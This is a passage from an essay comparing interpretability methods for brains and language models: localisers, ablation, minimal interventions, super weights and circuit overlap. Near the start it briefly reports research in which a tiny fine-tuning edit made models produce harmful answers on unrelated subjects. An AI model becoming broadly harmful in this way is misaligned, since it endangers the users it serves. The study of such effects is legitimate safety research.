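This finding is less paradoxical than it sounds, because later layers can override a fact that an earlier layer supplies. Finding the layer that supplies the fact therefore doesn't tell us which layer is the easiest place to change it. The finding is a problem for anyone who equates understanding with knowing a fact's location. It is less of a problem for the claim that understanding gives control, since someone who understood the whole system would also know what later layers do with the fact.

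Even a very small edit can have broad effects. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained language models on narrow sets of harmful answers and found that the models became harmful on unrelated subjects too. They needed only a single rank-1 adapter, an addition to one table of weights that can push the table's output along only one direction. Measured by the number of sites changed, this is close to the smallest intervention possible. Steering vectors can also have unwanted effects. Someone who tests only the intended change could therefore wrongly believe they have precise control.

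### Breaking a behaviour and producing one

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing one particular weight, out of billions, could destroy a language model's ability to produce sensible text. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step, rose about a thousandfold, and its accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing.

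Changing the super weight is a minimum intervention if the target is "anything other than sensible text", because nobody can change fewer than one weight. But someone can know about the super weight without knowing how the model forms a sentence, and can't use that weight to make the model write in French.

Breaking a system can be much weaker evidence of understanding than changing it in a specific way, as the microprocessor helps to show. Suppose somebody either understands the chip, and so always picks a suitable transistor, or picks one at random. In Jonas and Kording's experiment, 1,560 of about 3,510 transistors stopped all three games. A guesser would therefore stop every game 44 per cent of the time, so success multiplies the odds that the person understands the chip by only 2.25. Another 186 transistors stopped exactly one game. If these were evenly divided, 62 would stop only *Donkey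 Kong*. A guesser would find one of them less than 2 per cent of the time, so success would multiply the odds by about 57. A guesser trying to make the player jump exactly twice as high would almost never succeed.

We should compare a success with what the best simple search could achieve, as well as with random guessing. A random guess would have almost no chance of finding the super weight among billions of weights, but Yu and colleagues found it with a single run of the model by looking for abnormally large activations. The same comparison is needed when the success is producing a behaviour, because a clinician can tune an electrode by trial and error until a tremor stops.

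The difference between breaking a behaviour and producing one is also a matter of degree. Stopping a patient's seizures breaks a behaviour, but stopping them while preserving speech and memory is a much more specific goal, which fewer operations will achieve. The predictions about the worm also differ in how specific they are. The prediction that some DD neurons matter and their near-identical neighbours don't could more easily have failed than the prediction that losing PDB will affect movement, which many different results would satisfy.

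### How far each claim holds

Understanding a circuit doesn't guarantee control over it if control means naming the *fewest* interventions. The complexity results showed that even someone who knows every connection in a network and what every neuron computes may face a search too long to finish. Failing to find the minimum is therefore poor evidence that a person doesn't understand the circuit. We can reasonably expect someone who does understand it to predict what a proposed intervention will do, including on inputs they haven't seen, and to rule out many sites that can't help. Yan and colleagues did some of this with little more than a wiring diagram.

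Steering a system to a single target doesn't show that anyone understands it. Deep brain stimulation, edits to layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact, and the super weight all show that people can change a system from a few sites without knowing how it normally works. Control is much stronger evidence of understanding when somebody can reach many different targets, chosen by someone else, with almost no trial and error. A short program that does this must rely on some regularity in the circuit.

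An automated search could find a program that takes a target result and lists the sites in a circuit where intervening would produce it. A neuroscientist could use this program to get the intended result every time without being able to explain why those sites were the right ones. To understand the circuit, they would also have to understand the program.

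## Where the comparison between brains and artificial networks holds and where it fails

A surgeon who can treat a patient through one site has good reason not to use three, because each may require another operation. But software can change a million of a language model's weights as easily as one. Gurushankar and Grover therefore say they can find "no natural reason" to look for minimal interventions in artificial networks. Editing only a few connections might matter in a network built into hardware, but they don't consider this a relevant problem today.

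### Reasons to make few changes

Their remark is about practical motives. They also had a theoretical reason for requiring the fewest changes, which was to exclude anyone who replaces the system with a different one. This reason is stronger for artificial networks, because a developer can retrain every weight in a language model until it gives the desired answers without learning anything about its circuits. Nobody can do that to a patient's reward network. Counting sites is therefore a useful test of understanding in artificial networks, even if it saves no work.

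A more practical reason to make few changes is to avoid side effects, but the number of sites predicts side effects poorly. A single rank-1 adapter made language models harmful on unrelated subjects, and removing one weight could destroy a model's ability to write sensible text. A surgeon has to use the number of sites as a rough guide to harm because they can't try the operation on the same brain first, whereas a developer can measure side effects directly by running the altered model on thousands of unrelated prompts.

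Researchers also want explanations that a person can follow, which is a reason to look for small circuits but not a reason to make few changes. Even a small share of a network can be a lot to follow. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found circuits for ten tasks in five language models in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* On average, the circuit for making a verb agree with its subject contained 0.71 per cent of a model's connections, and the circuit for recalling an object's colour contained 3 per cent. In GPT-2 small, which is far smaller than any of these models and has 32,000 connections, 3 per cent would be 960 connections.

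Small interventions are easier to analyze. An edit that changes three weights has only seven combinations of changes to test, so a researcher can find out which changes are needed and what each contributes. An edit to 30 weights has about a billion combinations. But a small edit is not necessarily easier to prove safe, because changing one weight can affect the output for every input.

### A language network found with a brain scanner's test

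Neuroscientists locate the human language network with a test called a localiser. They scan the brains of people reading sentences and lists of made-up words, then pick out the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this test to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words. They then used a statistical test to compare each unit's activations on the two sets, where a unit is one number in the output of one layer. The units that most reliably responded more strongly to sentences made up the model's "language network".

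The researchers then set these units to zero in ten of the models. For five of the ten, they show the effect on one prompt, "The quick brown fox", which all five normally completed with "jumps over the lazy dog". When the researchers silenced the top 1 per cent of language units in Mistral, it wrote little but "fox" and "fool". It still finished the sentence correctly when they silenced the same number of randomly chosen units.

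Scores on three standard sets of language tests also fell after the researchers silenced only 0.125 per cent of units, which is about 164 of the 131,072 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The effect size (the difference in average scores divided by their spread) was 0.8 when they silenced language units and 0.1 when they silenced random ones. Silencing language units impaired judgements of grammar and sentiment much more than performance on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

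The language units also responded to new material much as the brain's language areas do. They responded most to sentences, less to scrambled real words or to grammatical nonsense, and least to scrambled non-words. They responded less to equations and computer code than to ordinary language. Random units responded differently.

Damaging random units doesn't have this effect, but that doesn't show that the units selected by the localiser are specifically for language. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the localiser picked out a few "outlier" units, whose activations can be 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Storing these activations less precisely can be enough to ruin a model, and setting them to zero is a much bigger change.

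Their objection is partly wrong, because large activations alone don't put a unit at the top of the ranking. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t-statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by a measure of how much the individual values vary. If one unit's activations are all exactly 20 times another's, the difference and the variation are both 20 times larger, so the two units get the same score. But an outlier that reliably responds more to sentences would still rank highly, and a random sample of 164 units would probably miss most of the outliers, so the random control can't rule out an effect of outliers.

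A later study by Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used better controls. It compared grammatical sentences with nearly identical ungrammatical ones for 67 points of English grammar in seven models. For each point, the researchers ran the localiser separately on two halves of the sentence pairs and found that between 63 and 95 per cent of the selected units were the same. They then took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" and ran the localiser again. The overlap fell to 1.03 per cent, about what chance would produce, whereas a localiser that simply selected outliers should have picked the same units again.

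Silencing the selected units lowered accuracy on new sentences by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. Replacing activations with their mean instead of zero also hurt performance more when applied to the selected units than to random ones. But two models account for much of the average, with drops of 20.91 and 12.72 points. The other five dropped by an average of 3.9 points, and one of them by only 0.76.

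### One network or many?

According to its proponents, the human language network responds to both grammar and word meaning. If language models are organised in the same way, different language tasks should use many of the same parts. Hanna and colleagues tested this by comparing circuits for five "formal" tasks, such as agreement and forming plurals, with circuits for five "functional" ones, such as recalling capital cities. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections found in both divided by the number found in at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11.

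The median overlap between circuits was 0.15 for two formal tasks, 0.11 for two functional tasks and 0.11 for one of each. Most of these overlaps were larger than chance, but they don't show that there is a single network for language. When the researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks, circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. Circuits that share few connections may therefore still support related tasks.

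Kryvosheieva and colleagues found much more sharing within agreement. The units for different kinds of agreement between a noun and words like "this" or "these" overlapped by 69 per cent on average, and the units for different kinds of subject–verb agreement by 40 per cent. The units for quantifiers such as "every" and "no" overlapped by only 2 per cent. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Hanna and colleagues, who counted connections instead of units and used a different measure of overlap. Still, neither study found one set of parts that serves all of grammar. No unit in any of the seven models was among the top 1 per cent for all 67 points of grammar.

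The localiser worked less well outside language. AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units involved in demanding reasoning, by comparing hard and easy arithmetic. To find units involved in "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe, they used a neuroscience test that compares stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or maps. They found specialised units for reasoning in only three of ten models, and for theory of mind in only four.

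Two members of that team took part in a larger test of 11 language models and five models that also process images, reported in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025). The controls were random units and the units with the lowest activation. Silencing the supposedly relevant units did no more damage than silencing the controls. On one set of mathematics problems, silencing the least active units did the most damage. On theory-of-mind questions, silencing the units selected for arithmetic did more damage than silencing those selected for theory of mind.

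*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports a more positive result from 20 models, also using the least active units as a control. Ablating the units selected for theory of mind generally impaired the models' ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The disagreement with Jamaa and colleagues suggests that a localiser that works for language won't necessarily work for other abilities, even in the same kind of model.

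### What the same operation means in each system

In both fields, researchers can choose parts by their responses and silence them to see what happens. Whether the result means the same thing in both depends on several differences between the systems.

The clearest difference is access. The 2021 definition's main assumption is that the agent has the source code, which is already true for any language model whose developers publish its weights but is a distant hope for brains. Gurushankar and Grover, however, see no practical motive for making few changes in artificial networks, while in brains there is one. Hanna and colleagues point out that causal evidence from humans comes mostly from accidental brain damage or from magnetic stimulation through the skull, which is imprecise. Researchers can control individual neurons with light, but only in other animals. Hanna and colleagues were also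 limited in which models they could study, and chose ones with 2 to 8 billion parameters because they lacked the memory and computing power to find circuits in larger ones.

Exact repetition lets an experimenter measure the effect of an intervention on a single case, which is possible in a language model but not in an animal. Suppose an animal responds on 70 of 100 normal trials and on 60 of 100 trials with a brain area silenced. Even if silencing has no effect, random variation would produce a difference at least this large roughly one time in seven. More trials would give a better estimate of the average effect, but not the effect on any single trial, because the experimenter can't rerun the same moment with the area active. In a language model, the experimenter can run the same prompt with and without the ablation, and any change in the output is an effect of the ablation. This removes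 noise between runs, but the effect can still vary between prompts and models, as the range from 0.76 to 20.91 points shows.

Learning makes results harder to combine in animals than in artificial networks with fixed weights. An animal may relearn a skill after a lesion, and it also learns from taking part in the experiment, so a second lesion acts on a brain that the first has already changed. In a network with fixed weights, the thousandth ablation acts on the same network as the first, so researchers can combine the results as if they had done all the tests at once.

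Feedback matters in both brains and language models, but it works differently. Activity in a brain can return to the neurons it came from within a fraction of a second, so an intervention can soon alter the input to the neurons it targeted. In a standard language model, signals pass through the layers in one direction, but each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. The result of an intervention can therefore depend on the length of the response. AlKhamissi and colleagues scored a model by which of the listed answers it gave a higher probability, while Jamaa and colleagues had the model write its answer. If an ablated model gives the right answer a probability of 2 per cent, the wrong one 1 per cent and irrelevant words the remaining 97 per cent, it passes under the first method but will almost always fail under the second.

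The word "unit" also means different things in brains and in models. In brain research, it can be a single neuron or, in scans, a small block of tissue containing a great many neurons. AlKhamissi and colleagues' units are individual numbers in the model's running total. Setting one to zero removes whatever all the earlier layers had contributed to it, so it can be a much larger intervention than silencing one neuron in one layer. Silencing 1 per cent of a model's units is therefore not comparable to damaging 1 per cent of a brain. Hanna and colleagues divide the model into attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them, so "1 per cent" means something different again in their work.

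The most serious difference in the language-network study is that a text-only model receives every task as text. People with damage confined to the language areas can have severe trouble with language and still do arithmetic, reason and understand what others believe, as researchers can show by testing them with numerals, pictures or gestures. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't process the question and so fails every task. Ablation therefore can't show whether those units are specific to language, and that specificity was the most striking finding in humans. A model that also accepts images might allow a fairer test if the questions didn't depend on words.

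### Testing the tests

Researchers can check a method by applying it to a system whose workings they already know. Jonas and Kording did this with a microprocessor. Conmy et al. and Shi et al. did it with small networks, some of them made by translating a known program into weights.

Researchers can count a method's mistakes when they already know which units do the task. Suppose ten of a network's 100 units do the task, and a localiser selects 12 units, including nine of those ten. It has found 90 per cent of the relevant units, and a quarter of its selections are wrong. Nobody can calculate these figures for a language model, because nobody knows which of its units are relevant. AlKhamissi and colleagues could only compare the damage from disabling the selected units with the damage from disabling random ones, and a localiser could pass that test even if many of the units it selected played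 no part in the task.

When a method is tested on a known system, failure is more informative than success. If the method can't find a circuit that researchers built themselves, they need a good reason to trust it on one that nobody designed. If it does find the circuit, that may be because a program translated into weights can lack the backups and partial overlaps that training produces. Success on one network also may not carry over to another. Setting parts to zero worked perfectly on Conmy and colleagues' small networks but is a poor guide to which parts matter in GPT-2 small.

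A good test system should therefore share the features that make brains difficult to reverse engineer, such as compensation for damage and many feedback loops. Testing a method on a system that lacks one of these features can't show how well the method handles it. No artificial system will have every relevant feature of a brain, so researchers still need to test successful methods in animals.

### Porcelain and the System/360

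In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij doubt that results from artificial networks can carry over to brains, and they reject reverse engineering as a way to study minds or brains. They begin with two historical cases of reverse engineering and argue that these require incompatible kinds of reasoning.

The first is porcelain, which Europeans imported from China for centuries before they could make it. An alchemist in Saxony produced true porcelain in 1708, after long experiments by many people and attempts to steal the recipe. Potters could compare a new product with the original for whiteness, translucency and other properties, and each match made it more likely that they had made the same substance.

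The second is IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. The Soviet Union and its allies had a working clone by 1971, built with the help of espionage and licences. The clone had to run the same programs and give the same outputs, but it could work quite differently inside. One clone model combined three features for handling instructions that no single IBM machine had. Comparing the two machines' parts, or their moment-to-moment activity, would have been a poor way to tell whether the clone worked. Guest and colleagues point out that two identical laptops can show completely different pictures, and that two very different computers can play the same video.

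Guest and colleagues object that neuroscientists call the brain a computer but judge their models by how closely the models' activity matches the brain's. AlKhamissi and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in the language-network study. They used the activity of model units to predict people's brain responses to the same sentences, and the language units predicted them better than random units did when the researchers used only a small share of the model. If Guest and colleagues are right, this result is no evidence that the model and the brain compute in the same way. Even if they are wrong, the evidence is weak, because model units can track the same features of a sentence as the brain does but use them differently or not at all.

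The System/360 also shows why similar behaviour doesn't help someone who wants to intervene. An engineer who knew every circuit in the Soviet clone might still not know which part to replace in a faulty IBM machine that runs the same programs. Similarly, a surgeon could not learn where to put an electrode from a language model that matched human language perfectly.

The objection about correlation doesn't apply to the ablation results, because they come from changing the model. AlKhamissi and colleagues cautiously suggest that, because language units are important in both systems, the two may share computations as well as representations. But the similarity they found is very general. A radio and a telephone both go silent without a loudspeaker, though they process signals in very different ways. To support the claim that the systems share computations, researchers would need to show that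 many specific interventions have matching effects in both, and they currently can't make most of those interventions in a human brain.

Guest and colleagues' case against reverse engineering the brain is less convincing as an objection to the 2021 definition. People made porcelain and the System/360 using recipes or plans that others could steal, but nobody designed the brain, so there are no plans to find. However, reverse engineering porcelain and the System/360 meant copying them, and much of Guest and colleagues' criticism is aimed at the idea that we must be able to build a mind to understand one. Gurushankar and Grover instead want to predict which changes to an existing system will produce a chosen behaviour. That goal doesn't require a copy or a designer, although it faces a related obstacle. Guest and colleagues note that, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can always determine whether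 two computers are functionally equivalent, and the undecidability proof for the 2021 definition rests on the same theorem.

Trained networks fit neither historical case well. Developers choose the architecture, the training data and the training goal, and they have a record of every weight. But they didn't design the attention heads that find indirect objects, and they have no documentation of what those heads are for. In this respect a trained network is more like a brain than a System/360, and this is one reason for the two fields to share methods.

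Researchers can use the same method on brains and language models without assuming that the two work alike. They can use a localiser to identify candidate units in a language model and then test those units by ablation in the same model, and both steps could be sound even if brains were organised quite differently. Hanna and colleagues make no claim about the brain's language network, and ask only whether language models have the organisation that others have attributed to brains. They ask partly because many researchers already use language models to represent language in the brain, and knowing whether the models have a separate language network could help to show whether that use is justified. Their results only partly support it.
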